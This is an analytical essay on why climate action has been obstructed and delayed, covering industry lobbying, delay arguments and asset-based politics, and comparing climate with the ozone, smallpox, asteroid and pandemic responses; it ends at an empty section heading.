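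ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, that its research had produced nearly 150 papers, and that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Exxon Mobil dismissed its own researchers' climate predictions* quotes him as adding that some critics had misrepresented the company's support for effective policies. The company has also accused Oreskes, who co-wrote the study, of a conflict of interest because she did paid work for a law firm that is suing oil companies. The firm says she worked three and a half hours for it in 2017. The study disclosed her work and said the firm had no part in the research.

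Spitler is right that much of the research was public. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. But this doesn't explain why executives called climate models useless when the company's own had worked well. Anyone can check the projections against measured temperatures, regardless of what Oreskes was paid.

If Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists, as the study indicates, then governments could learn the same things from their own experts. The Charney panel had already told the American government most of them in 1979. Any effect Exxon had on policy must therefore have come mainly from making known facts seem less reliable, rather than from keeping them secret.

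### Twelve arguments for waiting

People who accept the science can still argue against doing much about climate change. In *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues sorted such arguments into 12 types in four groups. They drew up the list from their experience as social scientists, then refined it using testimony on climate bills in Massachusetts and media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. The examples below are shortened from theirs.

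| Group | Argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individuals should act | BP invited people to work out their own carbon footprint |
| | Others emit more | The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing factories in a country with 1.8 per cent of world emissions |
| | Others will take advantage | An Australian youth politician said that if Australia stopped emitting, other countries would emit more |
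| Push weak solutions | Technology will solve it | A British minister said he had heard that electric planes were on the horizon |
| | Fossil fuels are part of the solution | The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, said so of his industry |
| | We are already leading | The British government answered a specific question on policy by praising its own record |
| | Only voluntary measures | Germany's Free Democrats refused to prescribe sustainable behaviour by regulation |
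| Stress the downsides | It hurts the poor | A British minister said a tax on flying would hit hard-working families |
| | It threatens basic living standards | A petroleum lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil-fuel use ended tomorrow |
| | Only a policy nobody minds will do | A German minister defended a low carbon price for the sake of social peace |
| Surrender | Change is impossible | A New York Times article called the necessary reorganisation scarcely imaginable |
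| | It is too late | Franzen's New Yorker essay said we must admit that we can't prevent the apocalypse |

Lamb and colleagues point out that many of these arguments are partly true and that people may make them in good faith. They did not measure how often people use each one or whether it works.

To measure how often different climate claims appeared, Travis Coan and colleagues (2021) trained a computer program to recognise them in about a quarter of a million documents that conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. The blogs mostly attacked the reliability of climate science and scientists, while the think tanks increasingly attacked climate policy and renewable energy. Outright denial that people are dangerously warming the planet was less common than either kind of attack.

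The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later ran the same program on transcripts of about 12,000 YouTube videos. Between 2018 and 2023, claims that there is no warming fell from 48 to 14 per cent of contrarian claims. Claims that solutions won't work rose from 9 to 30 per cent, and attacks on the reliability of scientists and campaigners rose from 23 to 35 per cent.

EBU Spotlight's *From climate science to economic fear* collected 70,000 posts on X from seven European countries in the five months before the 2025 UN climate conference. It describes a campaign that relied more on fear of economic loss than on factual debate. This fits a shift towards attacking solutions, although five months is too short to show a trend.

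In the 1990s, opponents of climate policy were already using arguments that didn't dispute the science. One slogan of the 1997 advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, "It's not global and it won't work", attacked the treaty's fairness and effectiveness. Attacks on the science have also continued. In 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five scientists who dispute mainstream conclusions about warming, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. Opponents seem to use whichever argument suits the audience, and fewer audiences now believe that the planet isn't warming.

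### When an objection is fair

Climate policies can be expensive, unfair or badly designed, and people must be able to say so. Lamb and colleagues suggest that an objection turns into delay when it misrepresents the facts, stirs up conflict where agreement is possible, or implies that action is impossible. Intent is a poor guide because outsiders can seldom establish it, so Stecuła (2025), in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*, uses "misinformation" for any falsehood about climate change, deliberate or not.

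It is easier to check whether an objection is sound than to establish why someone raised it. Some objections rest on a factual error. A minister who said that a tax on flying would hurt ordinary families ignored that richer people fly much more, which makes it one of the fairest green taxes. Other objections rest on a one-sided comparison. A petroleum lobbyist compared keeping fossil fuels with giving them all up overnight, which hardly anyone proposes, and left out the harm from continuing to burn them.

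An objector can also say what would satisfy them. Suppose a carbon tax of $50 a tonne costs a poorer household $300 a year and a richer one $1,000. If the government divides the revenue equally between them, each gets $650 back and the poorer household is $350 better off. Someone who opposed the tax for the sake of the poor should now support it or name another problem. A coal miner who will lose his job can easily name one, because $350 doesn't replace a wage. His objection is fair and calls for a different remedy, such as a pension or retraining.

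Fossil fuel companies have adopted the language of justice. The American coal company Peabody Energy promoted coal as a cure for poverty in developing countries, and The Nation's *Big Oil's Delay Tactics Are the New Climate Science Denialism* describes oil company marketing that invokes the poor, the marginalised and women. But showing that an advertisement is insincere doesn't establish whether a village needs electricity or how to supply it most cheaply.

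Some critics of delay define denial too broadly. *Climate Denial as Alienation* (2024) counts any plan as denial if it would take longer than two or three decades to reach net zero, including Nordhaus's preference for modest early cuts. It also counts Savulescu and Persson's moral enhancement, on the grounds that it is a technological way of avoiding a political problem. This definition makes deniers of many worried environmentalists and puts an oil lobbyist in the same category as an economist who wants a worldwide carbon price. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, notes that campaigners can cause delay too, for example by insisting on transformation and rejecting smaller steps.

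The argument that the failure to act on climate change should lead planners to prepare for failed cooperation on human survival comes close to the "change is impossible" argument for delay. It need not cause delay if planners keep trying to cooperate while they prepare, but it does if a government cites it to claim that cutting emissions is pointless.

### Who obstructs, and where

*Climate Obstruction*, edited by Roberts, Milani and colleagues (2025), is the most comprehensive survey of the subject, with contributions from more than a hundred scholars. It comes from the Climate Social Science Network (CSSN), which is based at Brown University. The survey covers obstruction by the fossil-fuel industry, electricity companies, carmakers and other transport firms, agribusiness, public relations firms and the political far right. These groups work through the media, regional and local politics,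 and the UN talks, and they also resist plans for adapting to warming.

Public relations firms connect many of these groups. According to Aronczyk and colleagues, the firms gather intelligence on environmental groups and government agencies, commission friendly research and polls, and exchange staff with trade associations and regulators. Agencies have hired more than a hundred social media personalities since 2017 to promote Shell and BP. Seven major news organisations, including Reuters and The New York Times, have carried content or hosted events favourable to fossil-fuel companies, and some produced the content in their in-house studios.

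The methods differ by country. A comparison of press coverage in Brazil, Britain, China, France, India and the United States found that climate scepticism was largely confined to the American and British press. In Brazil, researchers have linked beef production to more than half of the country's emissions, but newspapers hardly mention the connection, so the industry has little need to spread doubt about it.

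Delegates at the UN climate talks can obstruct without mentioning science. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) describes tactics such as keeping an issue off the agenda, hindering the collection of information about it, supporting ambiguous wording, and preferring more discussion to a decision. In a briefing, CSSN (2025) lists 14 tactics, beginning with outright rejection of a text, and says that both fossil-fuel producers and wealthy countries have long had too much influence over the pace and agenda. On that view, rich countries obstruct when they stall on climate finance, just as oil exporters do when they strike out references to oil.

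About one in 25 people at the 2025 climate conference represented fossil-fuel interests, according to Mongabay India's *Obstruction tactics delay climate action says global assessment* (2025). The public relations firm Edelman, which has worked for major fossil-fuel companies, ran official communications for Brazil, the host. Still, the number of lobbyists is a weak measure of their influence. They have no vote, and one oil-exporting state can have more effect by withholding its consent than a thousand lobbyists can.

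### Why owners of threatened assets fight so hard

Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale (2021) attribute the intensity of the conflict to what people own. Coal mines, oil fields and petrol-engine factories lose value if governments cut emissions, while seaside houses and farms in dry regions lose value if they don't. Owners of either kind of asset may face complete loss, and a group that may be wiped out fights harder than one facing somewhat higher costs. Colgan and colleagues call this existential politics, by which they mean the survival of industries, communities and ways of life, not of the human species.

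Suppose a coal plant earns its owners $100 million a year, so delaying its closure by five years is worth $500 million to them. A $20 million campaign that raises the chance of that delay by 10 percentage points would bring in $50 million on average, $30 million more than it costs. The extra pollution might do $750 million of harm, but spread over 10 million people that is $75 each. A 10-point better chance of avoiding it is worth $7.50 to each person, less than it would cost to travel to a protest.

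Ownership of fossil fuels is also concentrated, which makes the owners easier to organise. Ninety companies and state-owned producers account for nearly two-thirds of industrial greenhouse gases released between 1751 and 2010, as Wright and Nyberg note in Böhm and Sullivan's *Negotiating Climate Change in Crisis* (2021). Where the state owns the oil, the government takes part in climate negotiations that threaten its own assets.

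Wright and Nyberg use the term "predatory delay" for appearing to support the transition away from fossil fuels while slowing it to collect as much profit as possible. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by about 40 per cent by 2030. It weakened that target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Oil prices had risen in the meantime, and shareholders wanted the profits. BP may have been sincere in 2020, but even a sincere company will have trouble keeping such a promise under that pressure.

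If Colgan and colleagues are right, there is also some reason for hope, because the balance of power can shift as people come to own different assets. Each new solar farm or battery factory gives someone an asset that gains value from climate policy, and each coal plant that closes leaves one fewer owner to resist it. The early years are the hardest because the fossil fuel industry is richest then.

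### How much does obstruction explain?

Timmons Roberts, an editor of the global survey, blames the weak response on a failure to foresee and prepare for obstruction, according to Mongabay India. CSSN's *Climate Obstruction*, the network's summary of the book, argues that advocacy has not failed and that industries have sabotaged broadly popular policies. But people can want more action in general and still oppose a particular tax, as Washington State's voters did twice. A long list of obstructive acts also shows that companies tried to stop climate policy, but doesn't establish that they succeeded.

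False claims have some effect on individuals. *Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements* analysed an experiment with 1,721 people in 12 countries. Some of them read 20 real pieces of climate disinformation before judging whether various statements were true. Reading it made conservatives worse at telling true statements from false ones, but this does not show that disinformation changes how parliaments vote.

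The best estimate of how lobbying affected a particular climate decision concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) worked out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill by checking whether their share prices rose or fell with the odds of a cap in a prediction market. They estimated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent, and that companies expecting to lose had more effect per dollar spent.

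On that estimate, lobbying mattered a good deal, but the bill could easily have failed without it. The figure covers only one bill in one country. It also leaves out the think tanks, the advertisements and twenty years of organised efforts to spread doubt, which may have shaped what senators and voters believed before the lobbying began, so it is better read as a lower bound on the effect of obstruction.

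Comparisons between countries suggest a limit to how much doubt can explain the delay. Newspapers in China and India print little climate scepticism, yet the two countries' economic growth accounts for much of the rise in global emissions since 1990. Britain has had plenty of sceptical journalism but has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. It had closed most of its coal mines by the mid-1990s, for reasons unrelated to the climate, so few mine owners or miners were left to defend coal. This fits the theory about assets better than the idea that doubt itself decides the outcome.

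We can only roughly estimate what would have happened without obstruction. If the United States had cut its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by 2 per cent a year from 1998 onwards, it would have emitted roughly 30 billion tonnes less by 2025, which is less than the world now emits in a year. At the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the planet would be between 0.01 and 0.02°C cooler.

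If American action had led the whole world to hold these emissions at their 1997 level of 24 billion tonnes a year, it would have prevented about 230 billion tonnes by 2025, or 0.1°C of warming. The world would still be warming, but it would have far less left to cut. The importance of American obstruction therefore depends mostly on whether other countries would have followed. Melnick found that they passed more climate laws after Biden's election, which suggests that some would have. Earlier American demand would probably also have made solar panels cheap sooner.

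Obstruction therefore looks like a major cause of the weak response in countries with powerful fossil-fuel industries, and is probably the main reason the United States has kept reversing its policies. It can't be the main reason poor countries burned more coal. Obstruction and free-riding are also less separate as explanations than they seem, because lobbyists can discourage a government from acting by warning that other countries won't. Two of the arguments on Lamb and colleagues' list are of this kind.

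### Dangers with an industry behind them

If obstruction by companies and political groups is the main cause of the failure to act on climate change, similar obstruction should occur wherever a profitable industry creates a danger, as in the lobbying over rules for artificial intelligence. It shouldn't occur with asteroids or volcanic eruptions, because no industry profits from them. The climate failure would then be weak evidence about humanity's general ability to cooperate, and it would give much less reason to doubt that humanity can protect itself from natural dangers.

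Societies have sometimes acted on environmental problems even when industries stood to lose from it. A guest on Drilled, a climate podcast, gave acid rain, the ozone hole, lead and asbestos as examples. The guest thought climate change was different because fossil fuels are the largest industry in history, and because its leaders had studied those earlier defeats and decided they had to fight. Oil companies could keep selling petrol after removing the lead, but they can't make petrol without carbon.

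The size of the industry and the availability of a substitute may therefore predict resistance better than profit does. Planners can expect the most resistance when a precaution would destroy a large industry's main product, and less when the industry can sell a safer substitute. Doubt should also be easier to spread about a danger that has never caused a disaster, because there is no evidence like smokers' lungs or temperature records to settle the argument. Both points favour regulating a dangerous technology early, while the companies that sell it are still small, although the evidence of harm is weakest then.

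## When have countries dealt with a global danger together?

The companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals at first resisted regulation much as oil companies later did, by paying for their own research and calling the evidence speculative. But governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals only thirteen years after scientists first warned about them. Countries have also wiped out smallpox and begun to look for dangerous asteroids, though many handled Covid-19 badly. Comparing the response to climate change with cases like these can help show whether it is typical.

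### The ozone treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were drifting upwards and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a US Senate panel that there was no concrete evidence for the idea.

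American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, before their government banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Hardly anyone missed the sprays. European governments refused to follow, and Britain was especially reluctant because Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, exported a lot of them.

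The deadlock ended in the mid-1980s. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957, and the "hole" caught the public's attention. A year later DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes, endorsed an international limit. Its reasons remain unclear, but Sunstein thinks it probably expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. The earlier American ban had given DuPont a reason to start looking for them.

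In the negotiations, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted a freeze. The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before they had to cut, and a fund, initially of $400 million, helped them pay for the cuts. The treaty also provided for trade sanctions. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out several CFCs entirely. The world has since eliminated 98 per cent of ozone-destroying substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. But the chemicals last so long that scientists in 2006 did not expect the ozone layer to recover fully until about 2068.

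### What the United States expected to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, based on the skin cancer deaths and cataracts it would prevent. If no other country took part, the United States would still gain $1,373 billion from making the cuts, so it had no reason to free-ride.

The United States had good reason to act alone, but this would only have delayed the loss of ozone, because other countries were using more and more ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the estimates Sunstein cites, the world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

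The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions. The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave distant benefits a lot of weight. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures, based on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060, of about $1,130 billion in benefits and $235 billion in costs. Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained about $137 billion in benefits by acting alone, at a cost of $21 billion.

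The analyses that most influenced American officials projected that the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if every other country complied. Sunstein argues that perceived national interest explains the American decisions on both Kyoto and the ozone treaty. Europe was more reluctant than the United States to act on ozone but more willing to act on climate. Britain, for example, urged delay on ozone and later pressed for action on climate. This reversal is hard to explain if some governments are simply more responsible than others.

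In *The Worst of Times* (2008), a reply to a later printing of Sunstein's article, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The second objection matters less than it seems, because Sunstein doesn't vouch for the figures and claims only that officials acted on what they believed. A bigger difficulty is that the perceived cost of Kyoto was partly a product of obstruction, since American companies had spent years insisting that cutting greenhouse gases would be ruinously expensive.

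Scott Barrett, the economist who studied uncertain thresholds, gives more weight to enforcement than Sunstein does. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* finds an early model in a 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals, which banned hunting at sea, shared out the catch, and enforced both participation and compliance. Both explanations apply to ozone, since national interest gave the United States a reason to lead, while sanctions and payments brought in countries with less to gain. Ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, as Sunstein notes, so many developing countries had little reason to pay for the cuts themselves.

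### One country or every country

Barrett sorts global public goods into three kinds, according to whose efforts determine the outcome. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* illustrates them with an asteroid, smallpox and climate change. A single successful mission can deflect an asteroid. Smallpox disappears only if every country eliminates it, so success depends on the weakest country. The climate depends on all countries' total emissions.

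Suppose ten countries each have an independent 50 per cent chance of doing their part. The world has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe if one success is enough, but about a 0.1 per cent chance if all ten have to succeed. If the result depends on their combined effort, the world gets half of what it needs on average.

The incentives differ too. A country that deflects an asteroid to save itself saves everyone, and it is no worse off if the others don't contribute. Once other countries have eliminated smallpox, the last one has good reason to do the same, because otherwise it alone keeps the disease alive. No single country's emissions cuts decide the outcome for the climate, so each country is tempted to leave the cutting to others.

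### How smallpox nearly survived

Smallpox killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, perhaps twice as many as war, genocide and politically caused famine. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, began an intensive campaign in 1967. Health workers searched for cases, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. In 1977, they found the last naturally occurring case, in Somalia. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War.

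Foreign donors paid $98 million toward eradicating smallpox, and the affected countries paid $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease. In a 2015 interview with Claudia Dreifus for Columbia University's magazine, Barrett said that the world had "cooperated flawlessly" on smallpox and ozone.

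*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) puts the benefits of eradicating smallpox at more than 400 times the cost, yet the campaign struggled for money throughout. Each rich country could hope that another would pay, and no strong lobby pressed any of them to contribute. The WHO team later wrote that success had been uncertain even in the last few years. Governments barely found $98 million for the campaign, so a good return is not enough to make them pay promptly.

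Eradication can also fail because the last country with the disease has too little to gain. Suppose a poor country would have to spend $50 million to eliminate its remaining cases, and that doing so would save it $20 million and save other countries $500 million. It will stop unless the others pay at least $30 million of the cost. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* uses a formal model to show that such gaps can arise even when eradication would benefit the world overall, and concludes that eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

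Timing also helped, because Somalia still had a working government in 1977, which collapsed in 1991. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has been much slower, and by 2025 it had still not eliminated the wild virus from Afghanistan and Pakistan. Polio is harder to trace than smallpox because most infected people have no symptoms. Even so, the comparison suggests that one unstable border region can delay global eradication for decades.

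### Practising for an asteroid

Few people thought of asteroids as a practical problem until 1980, when scientists proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs. *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022) describes how American astronomers soon set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby objects more than a kilometre across. None of those they found seems likely to hit Earth in the next century. But by 2022 astronomers were tracking only about 25,000 of the million or more smaller objects that could destroy at least a city.

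In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid. It crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, and shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission needed no treaty and cost roughly $325 million, about as much as the smallpox campaign in unadjusted dollars.

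The warning system had its own test soon afterwards. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across. A month later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-supported group of observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3 per cent. IAWN gives notice when the chance passes 1 per cent, and it had also agreed that planning on the ground should start at 10 per cent.

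IAWN reported that the estimate rose to 3.1 per cent and then fell to 0.004 per cent by 23 February. Such swings are normal as observations improve. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers about 1.3 per cent of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance of a collision rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer touches Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. In March 2026, IAWN announced that new observations had also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

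While the odds were still rising, space agencies discussed what they might do. Michel, a member of the network's steering committee, told Scientific American in *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* that countries on poor terms with one another took part. Nobody had to pay for a mission or decide whose cities to protect first, so the episode tested the warning system much more than the response. Paying might not have been the hard part, though, since Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency told IFLScience in *An Inside Look At How Humanity Is Dealing With The Threat* that a mission would cost far less than the damage from an impact.

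Barrett's example of an easy problem is an asteroid that will certainly hit in 25 years. Marks worries about one that arrives with much less notice. An object ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, might not be visible until it is about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and could reach Earth within a year. Building a spacecraft to intercept it would take longer than that. By the time the danger was certain enough for any government to pay for a defence, it could be too late to build one. Somebody would have to build it beforehand, against an object that may not come for a million years, and nobody has.

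Action by one country can also create conflict with another. Marks imagines an American mission to push an asteroid away from the United States. As the asteroid's path shifted, the expected point of impact would cross Moscow before moving off the Earth. If the mission stopped halfway, the asteroid could hit Russia instead. The only mature technology for deflecting a very large object is a nuclear explosive, and many governments don't want anyone to keep one ready in space.

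### Covid-19 and the unfinished agreement

A pandemic involves all three of Barrett's problems. One laboratory can invent a vaccine for everyone. An outbreak that one country fails to contain can spread everywhere, and ending the emergency takes vaccination and care in many places at once.

In the Covid-19 pandemic, countries did best at developing vaccines, which a few of them could do by themselves. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first people outside trials received fully tested vaccines that December. New Zealand and Taiwan contained the virus well enough to keep deaths very low until the end of 2021, but the United States, Brazil and much of Europe did not. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, and the International Monetary Fund expected nearly $14 trillion in lost output by 2024.

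Countries did worst at sharing vaccines. Rich countries bought up most of the early doses, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. The virus was killing rich countries' own voters within weeks, which gave their leaders a strong reason to protect those voters first, so the failure to share didn't come from underestimating a distant danger.

In December 2021 governments decided to negotiate an agreement to respond better to the next pandemic. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone. No country can sign it until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them, as Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* explains. The annex was due in May 2026, but governments missed that date and extended the talks.

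Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous pathogen are meant to share samples and genetic data quickly, in return for a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. But they would hand over the data first, which would leave them little to bargain with if the vaccines went elsewhere, as they did in 2021.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries and three others, insisted that the sharing of pathogen data and the sharing of benefits go ahead only together. The African group wants the data to stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before they can use it. Some argue that companies can obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan answered that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return.

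A round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, although delegates thought positions were converging. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), they were still working out what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that after another round in November they were aiming for adoption in May 2027. Sixty countries then have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Even if they meet the new date, nearly five and a half years will have passed between the decision to negotiate and the first signature, whereas the vaccine took eleven months.

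The pandemic agreement is fairly good evidence for the argument's second premise, that the causes of the weak climate response are general. No fossil-fuel industry opposes the agreement, though drug companies care a great deal about its terms. Yet the negotiators work by consensus, and they are stuck on a dispute between rich and poor countries over who owes what to whom, as climate negotiators often are.

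### When rational countries let a catastrophe happen

Barrett's *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) argues that countries can each act sensibly, given their incentives, and still knowingly allow a disaster that they have the means to prevent and would all be better off preventing.

Suppose again that every country in the ten-country game suffers a loss unless all ten pay, but the loss is 0.5 instead of 5. If all ten pay, each nets 2. A country that stops paying gets 2.7 from the others' efforts and loses 0.5, so it ends up with 2.2, which is more than it would get by paying. Every country reasons the same way, so nobody pays, and each loses 0.5 when it could have gained 2. With a loss of 5, a country that stopped paying would lose more than it saved. Whether countries cooperate depends on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it, so they can fail to prevent even a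 serious disaster if prevention is expensive enough.

In an earlier article, Barrett (2013) argues that when the threshold for catastrophe is known, a treaty can easily coordinate countries if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, but treaties typically fail if the net benefit is smaller. He also argues that some circumstances that seem important may make no difference. For example, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop players from cooperating in his experiment with Dannenberg.

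Barrett's 2016 article is mostly about climate change, but it also covers drug resistance, nuclear arms control and the millennium bug. The millennium bug was about as easy to deal with as a worldwide problem can be. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Everyone knew exactly when the deadline was, and a bank that repaired its own systems protected itself first, whatever other banks did. Barrett wrote that nobody had yet proposed a politically acceptable way to limit climate change rather than just slow it.

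### Do treaties usually work?

The Montreal Protocol is one of more than 250,000 treaties. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' effects. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier.

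Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN's convention on children's rights to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties to look respectable and face few consequences for ignoring them.

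The researchers also compared four ways of getting countries to keep their commitments. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because each extra country gives negotiators another reason to weaken the text. Effects were largest around the time of signing, which suggests that attention and contact between governments may matter more than the law that follows.

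These findings fit both explanations of Montreal. Trade treaties worked with or without penalties, as expected if countries gain by keeping them. Elsewhere, penalties seemed to make up for weaker incentives. But the average for environmental treaties can hide a very successful exception, such as Montreal. Countries also choose which treaties to join, and a government willing to accept fines may already have intended to comply, so its compliance could be wrongly attributed to the fines. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are also hard to evaluate, because few countries remain for comparison. The review gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty changes much, but weaker reason to think that adding penalties would fix a particular treaty.

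Hoffman wrote that countries that wanted the pandemic treaty to matter would push for enforcement, but the version countries adopted has no penalties. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* also concludes from the review that enforcement matters, but still considers a treaty on distributing vaccines essential.

### What the successes had in common

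The table compares the five dangers, with rough judgements where no single figure exists.

| | Ozone loss | Smallpox | Asteroids | Covid-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few producers first, then nearly everyone | Every affected country, with help from donors | One capable country | A few to invent vaccines, nearly all to contain the virus | All large emitters |
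| Cost of acting | About $235 billion worldwide by 2060 | About $300 million | About $325 million for DART | Very high once the virus had spread | Trillions of dollars a year in investment, partly repaid in fuel savings |
| Does the harm fall on those who decide? | Yes, especially in rich countries | Mostly not, for the donors | Possibly | Yes, within weeks | Partly, but more on poor countries and later generations |
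| Substitutes or remedies | Safer chemicals by the late 1980s | A proven vaccine | Deflection, for smaller objects | No vaccine for most of the first year | Good for electricity and cars, poorer for flying and cement |
| Opposing industries | Strong at first, then changed sides | None | None | Some businesses, and drug companies on sharing | Very strong |
| Deadline | None, though the ozone hole came as a shock | None | An exact date, once astronomers find the object | Days or weeks | None that everyone accepts |

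Countries succeeded against ozone depletion and smallpox even though both efforts needed nearly all of them, so the number of countries needed does not explain why some efforts succeed and others fail. Deadlines don't explain it either, since countries eradicated smallpox without one and should have handled Covid-19 better despite facing the most urgent one. Covid-19 also harmed the people making the decisions, so that kind of exposure is not enough to ensure success.

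In all three successes, there was a workable remedy that was cheap for whoever had to act first, and no powerful industry was still resisting by the time countries acted together. Richer countries paid for those that had little to gain or couldn't afford their part. Climate change met almost none of these conditions in 1992. Solar panels and batteries are now cheap, but powerful industry opposition remains. Covid-19 had no cheap remedy in 2020, when the main way to stop the virus was to shut down much of ordinary life. Once a vaccine existed, supply was short and rich countries served themselves first.

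But five cases can't establish much. If we tossed a coin to decide whether each case had a given feature, that feature would perfectly separate the successes from the failures about one time in 16. With six features, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three. The successes also differ in kind. Countries have eliminated smallpox and nearly all CFCs, but have only rehearsed for asteroids.

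The sample may also make humanity look worse at preventing disasters than it is, because prevented disasters leave little to see. Programmers spent years fixing computers before 2000, and when hardly anything went wrong, many people concluded that there had been no real danger. Nobody can identify the people who would have died of skin cancer without the Montreal Protocol. Luck can have the opposite effect, because the world may look well prepared when a large asteroid simply happens to miss Earth.

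## Does the climate record predict the response to other catastrophes?

Of the five dangers just compared, countries did well against ozone loss, smallpox and, as far as rehearsals can show, asteroids. If all five are a fair guide to the next danger, the success rate is 60 per cent. The rate drops to 50 per cent if planners leave out asteroids because they expect the next danger to require action by nearly every country. It drops to zero if they keep only climate change because they expect a powerful industry to resist throughout.

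Forecasters often predict an event from a reference class, which is a set of past cases they treat as comparable. Every event belongs to many such classes, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference-class problem. An insurer faces it with a 30-year-old surgeon who rides a motorcycle, because surgeons, 30-year-olds and motorcyclists die at different rates. The insurer has records of thousands of people in each group, but a forecaster looking for close matches to an engineered pandemic soon runs out of cases.

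So the forecaster has to decide which features of the climate case matter. In one study, Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick found that the record has little bearing on advanced AI, because the people in power had so little to lose from warming. Work by Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, suggests that the record may be too encouraging, because climate change at least lets people learn as they go.

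### Six points of likeness

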